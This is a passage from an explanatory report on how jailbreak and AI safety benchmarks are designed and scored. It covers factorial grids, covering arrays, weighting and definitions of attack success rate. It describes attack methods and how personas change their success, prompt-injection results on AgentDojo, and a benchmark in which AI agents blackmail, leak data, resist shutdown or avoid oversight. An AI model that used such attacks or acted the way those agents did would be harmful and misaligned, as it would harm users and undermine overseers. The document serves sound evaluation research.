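This interaction does not depend on the scale, but its cause is less clear. Llama 4 started at 11.0%, so it could not have fallen by 16.8 points and had plenty of room to rise. Gringras also found that answers were more often sycophantic when the sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions. The sub-questions did this on 50.4% of items for Opus and 25.8% for Llama 4. But this was an exploratory analysis of what the models happened to write, so it cannot show that the repetition caused the sycophancy. Opus was also the main model used to build the test software, and Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the work with software built using another model.

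Map-reduce changed the question format as well as the number of steps. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple choice, and splitting the question usually removed the answer options from the parts that the model answered separately. Gringras put the options back in a smaller test on 200 bias and truthfulness items. This recovered between 40% and 91% of the loss for four models, but none of Llama 4's loss of 7.5 points. At least for those four models, the question format therefore caused much of the apparent effect of the deployment set-up.

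Format can also change which model scores higher. In another test, Gringras gave five models both multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same items. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 did better than Opus in multiple choice (57.1% to 42.1%), but Opus did better in the open-ended version (75.0% to 60.0%). The two formats also used different scoring methods, which may explain some of the reversal.

If results depend this much on the combination, a single safety score for each model may not mean much. Gringras estimated this with a generalizability coefficient, G. In its usual form it is

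G = V(models) ÷ (V(models) + V(error))

V(models) is the variance due to stable differences between models. V(error) is the variance in their average scores that comes from models doing relatively better in some conditions and worse in others. If G is close to 1, the models would keep roughly the same order under a new set of similar conditions. If it is close to 0, the order they have now is little help in predicting the new one.

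The estimate of G was 0.251, so only about a quarter of the variation in the combined scores would reflect stable differences between models. But the 95% interval runs from 0.000, which would make the combined score useless, to 0.879, which would be very good. The 60,112 runs do little to narrow that interval, probably because G depends on how models differ from one condition to another, and the grid has only six models and four benchmarks. Gringras concludes that a single combined score is a poor basis for deciding whether to deploy a model, but does not claim that the true value of G is zero.

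### The same attacks under different system prompts

For jailbreaks, the closest counterpart is an experiment in Park, Kim and colleagues' *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026). They held the attack prompts fixed and changed only the system prompt. One condition was the default state, and the other five each gave the target model a persona based on one of the "Big Five" personality traits, such as openness or agreeableness. None of the personas mentioned safety.

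Park and colleagues crossed these six states with seven small open-weight models, three attacks and 50 harmful goals, producing 6,300 attacked responses. One attack has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly, one uses the target's token probabilities to guide a search, and one evolves prompts that people wrote. The target models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates do not describe current systems. Without an attack, no harmful request succeeded in any state.

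The largest rise was on Llama-2-7B, where the conscientious persona raised the success rate of the probability-guided attack from 2% to 58%, or from 1 goal to 29. With the same persona and model, the evolutionary attack stayed at 16%. For the rewriting attack, the text of the paper gives a rise of 4 points, but the full results show a fall from 4% to 2%. A benchmark that used only the default state would therefore have ranked the probability-guided attack last of the three, although it was by far the strongest under the conscientious persona.

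Because the grid is balanced, anyone can calculate each persona's main effect by averaging its published rates over all 21 pairs of model and attack.

| Persona | Average change from default (points) | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +3.1 | −8 | +24 |
| Conscientiousness | +1.6 | −12 | +56 |
| Extraversion | −0.5 | −52 | +14 |
| Agreeableness | −4.9 | −52 | +10 |
| Neuroticism | +2.8 | −18 | +42 |

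The average effects are small, and every persona raised success in some pairs and lowered it in others, so no persona is simply safe or unsafe. Park and colleagues reach the same conclusion.

They report that at least one persona beat the default state in 18 of the 21 pairs. That count overstates how widespread the effect is, because in nine of the 18 the best persona led by 4 points or less, which is one or two goals out of 50. Taking the best of five personas would often produce a lead that small by chance. In seven pairs, the best persona led by 10 points or more.

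The large rise on Llama-2-7B also depended on the goals. When Park and colleagues used all 520 requests in AdvBench, the source of the original 50 goals, the success rate rose from 1.54% in the default state to 53.85% under the conscientious persona. But on two other collections, the same attack had a 0% success rate against this model in every state. A simpler judge scored those two collections, but the rise on the original 50 goals was also large with that judge, so the change of judge is unlikely to explain the difference. The persona effect therefore seems to depend on the combination of model, attack and goals.

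Ordinary role prompts had effects at least as large. Park and colleagues tested 15 from a public collection, using the probability-guided attack on two models. A creative-writing coach prompt raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 86%. A data-analyst prompt raised it to 74% on the same model but lowered it from 14% to 12% on Llama-2-13B.

Park and colleagues separated the trait from the wording by nesting ten paraphrases within each persona and testing them on one model with one attack. The trait explained about 74% of the variance among the 50 paraphrases. The five traits kept the same order as with the original texts, but their success rates changed. The original agreeable persona had a success rate of 6%, 8 points below the default state, while its paraphrases averaged 18.4%, 4.4 points above it. If the paraphrases are typical, a benchmark with only the original text for each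 persona would have got the direction of this effect wrong for most wordings of the agreeable persona.

Park and colleagues propose a State Sensitivity Indicator to summarise how much a model's attack success rate varies across the six states. It equals 1 − 2 × the standard deviation of the six rates, written as fractions. Against the probability-guided attack, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had similar default rates, 88% and 90%, but scores of 0.881 and 0.621. Because the indicator depends on percentage-point differences, a model whose rates are all close to 0% or all close to 100% must score near 1. Llama-3-8B scored 1.000 against the evolutionary attack because no attempt succeeded in any state, so that score cannot show whether the personas would have mattered against an attack that sometimes worked.

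In the main experiment, Park and colleagues generated all the attack prompts against each model in its default state, without a persona, and then replayed them under every system prompt. Because the prompts were optimised for the default state, a higher success rate under a persona is, if anything, an underestimate of what an attacker could achieve by preparing for that persona. A lower rate is ambiguous, because the persona may have made the model more robust or the prompts may be poorly suited to it. For example, the evolutionary attack's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2% under the agreeable persona, but an attacker who knew about the persona might have done much better than 2%.

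Park and colleagues checked this for the probability-guided attack by generating new prompts with each persona in place. The success rates changed by at most 4 points for six of the models. The largest change for Llama-2-7B was a fall from 54% to 42% under the neurotic persona. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack's success rate under the agreeable persona was 56% with either set of prompts, compared with 94% in the default state, so a poor fit between prompts and persona does not seem to explain that drop.

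The check has weaknesses. On average, 79.6% of the optimised texts were identical with and without the persona, so the search had barely adapted to the personas. The check also relied on a keyword judge, which had counted 53.2% of failed attacks as successes in an earlier comparison. It did not cover the evolutionary attack, so the fall from 54% to 2% remains unexplained. A fuller design would cross the state used to generate the prompts with the state used to test them.

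### When cells are missing

A grid can have missing cells because a model becomes unavailable, a call fails or nobody ran the combination. Suppose the worked example had no result for the story under SP-2, leaving rates of 1%, 5% and 40%. An analyst who assumes no interaction in percentage points would fill the gap with 44%, and one who assumes no interaction in odds would fill it with 77.6%. The true rate was 60%, which could not have been worked out from the other three cells. Statisticians say that the interaction is not identified, meaning that many values of it fit the data equally well.

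Missing cells can distort simple comparisons too. Gringras had to discard all of Gemini 3 Pro's sycophancy results because an older model had produced them. With direct calls, Gemini has the highest pooled safe rate of the six models, at 89.6%, compared with 85.2% for Opus 4.6. But the Opus figure includes the sycophancy benchmark, where it scored 49.0%. Without those 500 items, Opus's rate would be about 94%, higher than Gemini's.

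Bhatti and Vaddina analysed a much sparser grid, the published results of AgentDojo, a benchmark of indirect prompt injection against AI agents. The results cover 28 configurations, each a model with or without a defence, and 15 families of attack, but 12 of the families ran on only one configuration. For those 12, nobody can tell whether a high rate of harm comes from a strong attack or a weak configuration. Harm appeared to vary far more between attack families than between the tasks users had set. When Bhatti and Vaddina held the configuration fixed, most of that gap disappeared, and the spread was 0.151 for attack families and 0.126 for tasks.

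When configurations have faced different cases, the safest remedy is to compare them only on the cases they all faced, but this can discard most of the data. In AgentDojo it reduced 7,735 scenarios in 15 attack families to 478 in a single family, which made it impossible to compare attack families. Designers sometimes omit combinations on purpose, following a pattern that still lets them separate the main effects, but the gaps in AgentDojo don't follow such a pattern.

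Gaps in the combinations tested made one defence look harmful. Runs with that defence had a harm rate of 41.7%, higher than the pooled rate without it, but they covered only one attack family, while the undefended runs covered all 15. On that family, GPT-4o had a harm rate of 47.7% without a defence and 6.8% with the strongest one. When Bhatti and Vaddina compared matched runs, every defence lowered the harm rate.

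## What full crossing costs, and when a smaller design will do

Designers who leave combinations out on purpose usually do so to limit the number of prompts, because each new factor multiplies that number by its number of levels. Suppose the designer of the worked example, which has 5 system prompts, 20 goals and 4 scenarios, also wants to test three languages and to place each request both at the start of a conversation and later in it.

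| Factors | Prompts | Responses with 3 models and 5 repeats | Repeats per prompt and model if the budget is 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, goal, scenario | 400 | 6,000 | 5 |
| The same, in 3 languages | 1,200 | 18,000 | 1.7 |
| The same, at 2 points in a conversation | 2,400 | 36,000 | 0.8 |

These two modest additions multiply the number of responses the test needs by six. If the limit stays at 6,000 responses, the tester can't complete the largest grid even once.

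A large benchmark can also have very few responses in each cell. MMJailBench collected 261,120 responses, but only one for each combination of prompt and model. Because the grid is crossed, every response counts towards the averages for its framing, its image type and its carrier, and each framing has 2,720 responses per model. That is enough to compare framings on average, but a claim about one prompt on one model rests on a single response. Even with five responses per prompt, a prompt that succeeds 20% of the time will fail all five times in about a third of tests, since 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

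### More goals, more framings or more repeats

With a fixed budget, the tester has to decide what to have more of. Take 100 responses from one model, under one system prompt and one scenario, and suppose that the goals are a random sample of the goals the tester cares about. With G goals and R repeats of each, the variance of the measured success rate is

V(goals) ÷ G + V(chance) ÷ (G × R)

V(goals) is the variance of the true success rate across goals, and V(chance) is the average variance of a single response to a given goal. If half of all goals succeed 10% of the time and half succeed 50% of the time, V(goals) is 0.04 and V(chance) is 0.17. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is the square root of the total.

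| Goals | Repeats | Responses | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.6 |
| 20 | unlimited | unlimited | 4.5 |

Testing 100 goals once each is almost as precise as testing 20 goals an unlimited number of times each. Survey statisticians call the loss of precision from grouped observations a design effect.

Real results can be more uneven than this. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes IMPRESS, a benchmark that puts AI agents in workplace situations with no attacker and no harmful request, and records whether they take a harmful action such as leaking private data. Each scenario is a complete situation with its own role, background and tools, rather than a framing of a fixed goal. In the smaller version of the benchmark, 21 agents faced 1,396 scenarios and took the harmful action 20.9% of the time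 on average. If all scenarios had been equally risky, only about 10 should have drawn no harmful action from any agent, because 0.791²¹ is about 0.7%. The actual number was 577. When risk varies this much between scenarios, a benchmark with few scenarios can get a very unrepresentative set, and repeating the runs will not correct it.

Adding goals matters less when the aim is to compare two framings on the same goals. A goal that is easy under both framings does not affect the difference between them, so the variance of the framing's effect across goals replaces V(goals). If the framing helps about equally with every goal, a few goals are enough.

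A claim about a category, such as "fictional stories", requires more framings than a claim about one text. In the persona experiment, the original agreeable persona lowered the success rate in one test, but its paraphrases raised it on average. More goals or repeats with the original text would have made the estimate for that text more precise, but would not have shown that the paraphrases had the opposite effect on average.

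Repeats are worth running to measure how reliably a given prompt works or to check whether a rare failure exists. A prompt that succeeds 5% of the time has a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in 5 attempts. Raising that chance to 95% takes 59 attempts.

### Half of a factorial design

A fractional factorial design runs a chosen part of the full grid and still separates the main effects from one another. Take four factors with two levels each, marked − and +:

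- W, the system prompt: neutral (−) or strict (+)
- X, the framing: plain (−) or story (+)
- Y, the language: English (−) or French (+)
- Z, the format of the answer: free text (−) or a form (+)

The full design has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, and the tester would run each one with every goal. To get a half-fraction, the designer lists all eight combinations of W, X and Y, and sets Z to the product of their signs.

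| Run | W | X | Y | Z = W×X×Y | W×X | Y×Z | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | − | − | − | + | + | 20% |
| 2 | + | − | − | + | − | − | 20% |
| 3 | − | + | − | + | − | − | 40% |
| 4 | + | + | − | − | + | + | 20% |
| 5 | − | − | + | + | + | + | 20% |
| 6 | + | − | + | − | − | − | 20% |
| 7 | − | + | + | − | − | − | 40% |
| 8 | + | + | + | + | + | + | 20% |

The main effect of a factor is the average of its four + runs minus the average of its four − runs. In each group, every other factor is at + twice and at − twice, so the other main effects cancel. With 20 goals, the tester sends 160 prompts instead of 320.

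The drawback of this design is that the columns of signs for W×X and Y×Z are identical. An analyst estimates an interaction from its column, so the design gives a single number for the two interactions together. Statisticians call such effects aliased. W×Y is also aliased with X×Z, W×Z with X×Y, and each main effect with the interaction of the other three factors.

The invented success rates in the last column show how this can mislead, because two explanations fit them equally well. In the first, the story framing works only under the neutral system prompt, where it doubles the rate from 20% to 40%. In the second, the effect of the format depends on the language. The rate starts at 10%, and the neutral system prompt, the story framing, and either an English form or French free text each add 10 points. Repeating these eight runs can't separate the two explanations, but running one of the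 missing combinations could. A story in English free text under the neutral system prompt would have a 40% success rate under the first explanation and 30% under the second.

Half-fractions suit the early stage of a project, when a tester has many candidate factors and expects most of them to have little effect. Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, trace the design of such screening experiments to effect sparsity, the principle that only a few factors drive the result. That assumption is doubtful for jailbreaks when the factors are a system prompt and an attack, since the persona experiment found small average effects and large interactions. A tester can sensibly use a half-fraction to find the two or three factors that matter and then cross those fully.

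The method also fails when some combinations can't exist. Xie and colleagues study prompts built from optional components. Including every component would make a prompt too long, so all prompts must contain the same limited number of them. This rules out full factorials and ordinary fractional ones. The best substitute uses each component, and each pair of components, about equally often. With 10 components and 3 per prompt, there are 120 possible prompts, but 30 well-chosen ones can include every component 9 times and every pair twice. They tried their designs on a mathematics benchmark. In a jailbreak benchmark built this way, every prompt would contain three attack techniques, so the tester would need to add the plain requests separately.

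### Covering every pair of levels

Software testers can look for faults with fewer tests than a full crossing by using a covering array. A covering array of strength 2 is a set of tests in which every pair of levels from any two factors appears at least once. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (Tzanakis, 2017) gives the example of a system with four factors of three levels each, where 10 of the 81 possible tests cover every pair. The reduction grows with the number of factors. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) shows that 6 tests cover every pair of settings for 10 on-off switches, which have 1,024 combinations. By the formula it cites, 7 tests are enough for 15 switches.

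The 400-prompt example can be reduced to a covering array of 100 prompts, in which each pair of goal and system prompt appears once. The scenario for each pair depends on the remainder when the goal's number plus the system prompt's number is divided by 4. A remainder of 0 gives scenario A, 1 gives B, 2 gives C and 3 gives D.

| | G-01 | G-02 | G-03 | G-04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP-1 | C | D | A | B |
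| SP-2 | D | A | B | C |
| SP-3 | A | B | C | D |
| SP-4 | B | C | D | A |
| SP-5 | C | D | A | B |

The pattern repeats every four goals. Each row and each column contains every scenario, so every system prompt is paired with every scenario five times over the 20 goals, and every goal is paired with every scenario at least once. A smaller set could not cover all 100 pairs of goal and system prompt, because each prompt in the set contains only one pair.

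Covering only pairs reduces the number of runs here by just a factor of four because goals have so many levels. With two factors there would be no reduction, since covering every pair would mean running every combination. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, makes this point about image variants and text variants. It also notes that splitting a variant into two factors, its family and its level, allows a smaller array. That array is guaranteed to cover pairs of the narrower factors, but not every pair of complete variants.

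Pairwise coverage can miss any failure that needs three particular levels. Suppose a model gives harmful help only for G-07 under SP-3 with scenario B. The array includes G-07 with SP-3 only in scenario C, G-07 with scenario B only under SP-2, and SP-3 with scenario B only for other goals. It therefore covers every pair without revealing the failure. The array contains 100 of the 400 three-way combinations, so it would miss three out of four such failures.

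Tzanakis reports a review of 15 years of recalled medical devices in which testing every pair could have detected 97% of the defects, every three-way combination 99%, and every four-way combination 100%. Engineers trust pairwise testing because of figures like these, but they may not carry over to jailbreaks. The largest rise in the persona experiment came from one combination of model, persona and attack. A pairwise array could have covered that experiment with 42 of its 126 combinations, with a one-in-three chance of including this one. Also, a software fault usually appears every time its trigger does, while a chat model may refuse several times before it complies.

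For the same reason, covering a pair does not measure its success rate. Most goals meet each scenario in only one prompt, under one system prompt, so the result could be due to the goal, the scenario or the system prompt. Average success rates for the scenarios can also mislead, because each goal has the same scenario under SP-5 as under SP-1. Scenario A therefore gets G-03, G-07, G-11, G-15 and G-19 twice and the other goals once. If those five goals always succeeded and all the others always failed, scenario A would have a success rate of 40% and the other scenarios 20%, although the scenario made no difference. Dropping SP-5 would remove this imbalance. The remaining 80 prompts form what Tzanakis calls an orthogonal array, in which pairs of the same kind appear equally often rather than merely at least once. Even then, an interaction between goal and system prompt could look like an effect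 of the scenario, as in the half-fraction.

Pairwise coverage counts labels without regard to content, so two stories that differ only in their characters' names would count as two levels. In *RACC*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose measuring coverage from the target model's internal activations, so that near-duplicate prompts add little to it. This requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial systems rarely have.

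### Sampling the grid at random

A tester who mainly wants the average success rate over the whole grid can draw prompts at random, without assuming anything about interactions. If the true rate over the 400 prompts is 30% and each prompt gives one yes-or-no result, the estimate from a random sample of 100 has a standard error of about 4 points.

Individual combinations fare worse. A random sample of 100 prompts would leave about 31 of the 100 pairs of goal and system prompt untested, and about 19 of the 80 pairs of goal and scenario. Stratified sampling reduces the problem by dividing the grid into groups, or strata, and drawing a set number from each. The tester can also take more prompts from a group of special interest, but the estimate then has to allow for each prompt's chance of selection:

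estimated rate = (1 ÷ N) × the sum of yᵢ ÷ πᵢ over the sampled prompts

N is the number of prompts in the full grid, yᵢ is the result for prompt i (1 for success, 0 for failure, or the share of its repeats that succeeded), and πᵢ is the probability that the design selects prompt i. A prompt with a selection probability of 0.2 represents five prompts in the grid.

Suppose 5 of the 20 goals are severe, so that 100 of the 400 prompts contain a severe goal. The tester samples 60 of those 100 and 60 of the other 300.

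| Goals | Prompts in grid | Sampled | π | Successes | Estimated successes in grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 100 | 60 | 0.6 | 6 | 10 |
| Other | 300 | 60 | 0.2 | 24 | 120 |
| All | 400 | 120 | | 30 | 130 |

The raw rate is 30 out of 120, or 25%, while the estimate for the grid is 130 out of 400, or 32.5%. The raw rate is too low because half the sample came from the severe quarter of the grid.

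The correction works only if every prompt had a known, nonzero probability of selection. If someone picked the interesting cases by hand, those probabilities are unknown. If the designer excluded a combination, reweighting the others cannot make up for its absence. Very small probabilities also make the estimate unstable, because a single success from a prompt with a selection probability of 0.01 counts as 100 successes.

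The designer can select prompts at random and still cover every pair by shuffling which remainder stands for which scenario before applying the covering rule. Each of the 400 prompts then has the same one-in-four chance of selection, so the plain average of the 100 results is an unbiased estimate of the average over the full grid.

### Implausible combinations and filtering

Besides the combinations a designer chooses to leave out, some drop out because they make no sense, as when a form to fill in does not suit the goal. Deleting these prompts from a covering array can undo its guarantee. If scenario C is implausible for G-07, for example, deleting that prompt also removes the only test of G-07 under SP-3, so the designer should keep that pair and change the scenario. This is easy to do by hand for one prompt. In general, though, Serra and colleagues explain that finding the smallest covering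 array with forbidden pairs is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

Filtering removed about half of the scenarios written for IMPRESS. Chen and colleagues had language models write 100 scenarios for each pairing of five motives, such as avoiding oversight, with five kinds of harmful action, such as blackmail. They then removed near-duplicates and had a language model check the rest on five points, including realism and the absence of harmful instructions. This left 1,396 of the 2,500 scenarios. In a larger version with eight kinds of harmful action, 8,720 of 20,000 remained.

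The scenarios that passed the filter are unevenly spread. An even split would give each of the 25 pairings in the smaller version 4% of the scenarios, but the pairing of avoiding oversight with violence or self-harm has 1.1%, or about 15. The totals by motive can be worked out from the rates published for individual models, which correspond to whole numbers of scenarios if there were 346 for goal conflict, 314 for taking shortcuts, 283 for resisting shutdown, 270 for power seeking and 183 for avoiding oversight. These add up to exactly 1,396. Each motive started with 500 scenarios, so the filter kept 69% for goal conflict but only 37% for avoiding oversight.

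Chen and colleagues think the imbalance reflects reality rather than sampling bias, because some motives rarely lead to some harmful actions. They are probably right that forcing in incoherent scenarios would have been worse. But the final counts measure how often a language model wrote a scenario that passed a separate check, which may not match how often such situations arise at work.

All the agents faced the same scenarios, so the imbalance does not make comparisons between agents unfair. Comparisons between motives are less reliable, because a motive's average depends heavily on how many scenarios of each kind remain. Agents took the harmful action in 0.3% of blackmail scenarios and 41.5% of those about disclosing sensitive data. Suppose two motives both had a rate of 0% for blackmail and 40% for disclosure. The one with 20 blackmail and 80 disclosure scenarios would have a pooled rate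 of 32%, while the one with 80 and 20 would have a rate of 8%. Calculating a rate for each pairing and averaging those rates with equal weights, or with other weights stated in advance, avoids this problem, although a pairing with 15 scenarios will give a rough figure.

The filter also makes mistakes. People who rechecked 60 scenarios agreed with the automated check 78% of the time on realism and 80% on the absence of harmful instructions. Chen and colleagues report 83% agreement overall and say they counted a difference on any one point as a disagreement. These two claims can't both be true, because under that rule overall agreement could be no higher than the 78% for realism.

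### Prompts chosen because they work

Some designers select prompts by how models respond to them. MLCommons did this in a mild form when it screened its plain requests on earlier models. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak Distillation*, apply the idea to finished attacks. Running attack algorithms against every new model takes a lot of computation and tests each model on different prompts, so they wanted a fixed set that would still be hard for models not used to select it.

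They ran four existing attack methods on 200 HarmBench goals against four small open-weight "development models", which produced a large pool of attack prompts. They then tried each prompt on all four models and scored it from 0 to 4 by how many it jailbroke. The simplest selection rule takes the 500 prompts with the highest scores and breaks ties at random. A second rule goes through the goals in turn and picks prompts that jailbreak models not yet jailbroken for that goal. A combined rule takes the best prompt for every goal and fills the remaining 300 places by score.

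The test used ten other models, released between 2024 and 2025, that had played no part in the selection.

| How the 500 prompts were chosen | Average success rate (%) | Pairs of models separated, of 45 | Goals covered, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the pool | 53.1 | 39 | 190 |
| Highest scores | 81.8 | 32 | 155 |
| Goal by goal | 73.3 | 38 | 200 |
| Combined | 80.3 | 34 | 200 |

The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the published percentages. Two models are treated as separated if the 95% intervals around their success rates do not overlap.

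Success on four small models was a good predictor of success on other models. In a second test, the attack success rate was above 60% on all 13 models, including OpenAI's o1. That test left out the most resistant model from the first test, a version of Llama 3 with an added defence called circuit breakers, on which the high-scoring prompts succeeded only 7.0% of the time. Those prompts must have averaged about 90% success on the other nine models in the first test.

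The prompts separated only 32 pairs of models, down from 39, because so many models scored close to the maximum. The order of the models was fairly stable, however. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark without any of the original prompts, only 4 of the 45 pairs changed order.

The 81.8% is a fair result for these 500 prompts on these ten models. The models had no role in the selection, so the figure isn't inflated by choosing prompts that happened to succeed on them. But it is much higher than the average for the whole pool, estimated from the random selection at 53.1% on the same models. Reweighting the selected prompts can't recover that average, because low-scoring prompts had no chance of selection.

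Choosing by score also changes the benchmark's content. It dropped 45 of the 200 goals, and 28.0% of the selected prompts concern misinformation while 5.4% concern harassment. Those proportions weren't planned; they resulted from which prompts worked on four small models. The combined rule keeps all 200 goals and lowers the success rate by only 1.5 points, so it seems the better choice for most purposes. Under either rule, though, the factors are no longer crossed. A goal may appear with one attack method and not another, and each method is represented by its best prompts, so differences in success rate within the selected set are weak evidence of which method is stronger.

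## How many responses become one success rate

After a run, the tester has thousands of verdicts to turn into a few percentages. In the example of 5 system prompts, 20 goals and 4 scenarios with 5 repeats, each target model has 100 verdicts for every goal. The tester could average all of them, use only the first response under one system prompt and scenario, or count a goal as achieved if any of its 100 attempts succeeded. A paper could report any of these three percentages as "the attack success rate", although they estimate different things.

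### Three rates from one grid

A combination is one system prompt paired with one scenario, so the example has 20 combinations per goal. For one target model, let p(g,c) be the probability that a single response to goal g under combination c succeeds.

- The one-shot rate for a combination is the average of p(g,c) over the goals. It applies to an attacker who makes one attempt under those conditions.
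- The mean over cells is the average of p(g,c) over all goals and all combinations. It applies to a single attempt under a combination drawn at random from the designer's list.
- The any-success rate is the share of goals for which at least one of several attempts succeeds.

With one attempt per combination, a goal escapes only if all 20 attempts fail, so its chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p(g,1)) × (1 − p(g,2)) × … × (1 − p(g,20))

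The any-success rate is the average of this over the goals. If all K attempts at a goal have the same probability p, the expression shortens to

1 − (1 − p)^K

With a 5% chance under each of the 20 combinations, the any-success rate is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If the tester also counts all five repeats of each combination, K is 100 and the rate is 99.4%. The one-shot rate and the mean over cells are 5% in both cases.

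The formula requires independent attempts: for a given goal, the result of one attempt must not affect the chances of the next. Attempts are not independent if an attacker revises each prompt after reading the last refusal. They are also not independent if a tester sends the same prompt repeatedly with settings that remove the randomness from the model's output, because the extra responses are copies of the first. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, recommend reporting how many of the responses to each goal are distinct, after finding that a hundred attempts in part of their own test were close to one attempt repeated.

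### The same mean from different goals

The mean can hide large differences between goals. Each row below has a mean of 10% and allows 20 independent attempts per goal.

| How the goals differ | Mean | At least one success in 20 | Success in all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every goal succeeds 10% of the time | 10% | 88% | 0% |
| Half the goals succeed 20% of the time, the rest never | 10% | 49% | 0% |
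| One goal in ten always succeeds, the rest never | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the first row, an attacker who keeps trying gets help with most goals. In the last row, trying again makes no difference, and the developer has a short list of goals to fix.

When the chance of success is the same at every attempt, as it is for these goals, a 10% mean allows an any-success rate of at most 88%. Differences between goals can only lower that rate, but differences between combinations raise it. If one of the 20 combinations always works for a goal and the other 19 never do, the goal's mean is 5%, but its any-success rate is 100% rather than 64%. Converting a published mean into an any-success rate, or the reverse, therefore requires results for the individual goals and combinations.

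The last column of the table uses the strictest rule, which requires every attempt to succeed. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a similar rule that counts a jailbreak only if the judge returns a harmful verdict in all of k evaluations. As k rose from 1 to 10, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. When they turned off the randomness in the judge's verdicts, the rates did not fall. The drop therefore seems to measure how consistent the judge was, and is little evidence of how reliably the attacks worked. The test set also had only ten prompts.

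### Which combinations count, and for how much

A plain average over the grid gives every combination the same weight because the designer included each one once. Suppose the mean over the five system prompts is 20%. The designer then adds five very strict system prompts under which nothing succeeds. The mean falls to 10%, although the target model is no safer under any of the original prompts. The any-success rate does not change, because every goal that succeeded before still does. Adding combinations can raise that rate but never lower it.

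An estimate of how often harmful responses occur in ordinary use should weight each combination of system prompt, user goal and scenario by how common it is. A test of 50 goals under one system prompt, with one response to each prompt, produces 50 responses.

| Scenario | Successful goals, of 50 | Rate | Assumed share of harmful requests in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain | 1 | 2% | 90% |
| B: story | 5 | 10% | 4% |
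| C: profession | 3 | 6% | 5% |
| D: form | 11 | 22% | 1% |

The equal-weight mean is 10%, and the mean weighted by use is 2.7%. The second figure is only as accurate as the estimated shares of use, which the tester should set before seeing the results. The goals may need weights too, since a collection with equal numbers of fraud and weapons requests may not match what people ask for.

Averages over ordinary use don't apply to a persistent attacker, who can choose his scenario. If he knows which scenario works best and has one attempt, the relevant rate is 22%. If he can try all four, the relevant rate is the any-success rate, which can't be determined from these figures. It is 22% if the form succeeded on every goal that another scenario succeeded on, and 40% if no goal succeeded under more than one scenario. To find the exact rate, the tester has to count the goals in the log that succeeded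 under at least one scenario.

The any-success rate should also cover only what the attacker can vary. A user of the airline's booking assistant can rephrase a request but can't choose the system prompt. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, his four scenarios give an any-success rate of 18.5%. The 64% from earlier would apply to someone who could use all five system prompts, perhaps because five products run on the same model. The airline should calculate an any-success rate over the scenarios under its own system prompt. A company that makes the model could do this for each system prompt and average the results, weighted by how many people use each product.

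### When two rates are comparable

The same choices determine whether two published rates estimate comparable quantities, a requirement that Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. A comparison is meaningful if the rates meet this requirement and each one measures its quantity accurately, which is called measurement validity.

A reader has to know the goals, the success criterion, the attacker's access and resources, and how the testers combined the attempts at each goal. Papers often don't explain how the attempts were combined. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of the attack success rate were frequently ambiguous, that the published code often omitted the calculation, and that different papers used "Top-1" for different rules.

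One of their case studies concerns Generation Exploitation, a 2023 method that leaves the request unchanged and varies the target model's text-generation settings. The paper that introduced it reported a success rate of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for an established attack that searches for an effective suffix. But the suffix attack got only one response per goal, while Generation Exploitation got 392, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model then picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge.

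If every goal had the same chance of success on each response, a chance of 0.56% would produce an 89% success rate over 392 responses. The published figures are therefore compatible with a method that succeeds about once in 180 responses. We can't conclude that Generation Exploitation is weaker than the suffix attack, because nobody knows what the suffix attack would have achieved with 392 responses. As a fairer test, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring 392 of the 500 successive versions of each prompt that the suffix search had already produced.

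Another experiment tested the claim that some generation settings make models more vulnerable. It collected 49 responses to each of 100 harmful requests under each of 49 settings. The one-shot success rate stayed at around 20% under most settings and changed noticeably only at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is). But the any-success rate, which counts a request as a success if at least one of its 49 responses succeeds, rose with temperature.

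An invented example shows how this can happen. At a low temperature, 20% of goals always succeed and the rest never do, so the one-shot rate and the any-success rate over 49 responses are both 20%. At a higher temperature, the goals that always succeeded now succeed 88% of the time, and the others 3%. The one-shot rate is still 20%, but the any-success rate rises to about 82% because most of the other goals now succeed at least once. The real data had the same pattern: the chance of success fell for many requests, while more of the others moved from practically zero to slightly above it.

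The third case study concerns the baseline of plain requests. A large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods allowed each method about 50 attempts per goal but sent each plain request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of that comparison's 160 plain requests 50 times to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, the best method reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%.

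The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so the 5-point gap means little. The temperature of 2.0 is also far above normal settings, and some of the 160 requests were not really harmful. Even so, the result is a strong reason to give the baseline as many attempts as the attack.

A good log allows some of these comparisons after the event. Suppose the tester saved M responses for a goal, of which k succeeded. The chance that a random selection of K of them contains at least one success is

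1 − C(M − k, K) ÷ C(M, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With five saved responses and one success, the estimate for two attempts is 1 − 6/10 = 40%. A tester can use this to cut a run of 50 attempts down to the 10 that another study allowed. It can't stretch a run of 10 to 50, and it does not apply to attacks in which each attempt builds on the one before.

### Changing the number of attempts

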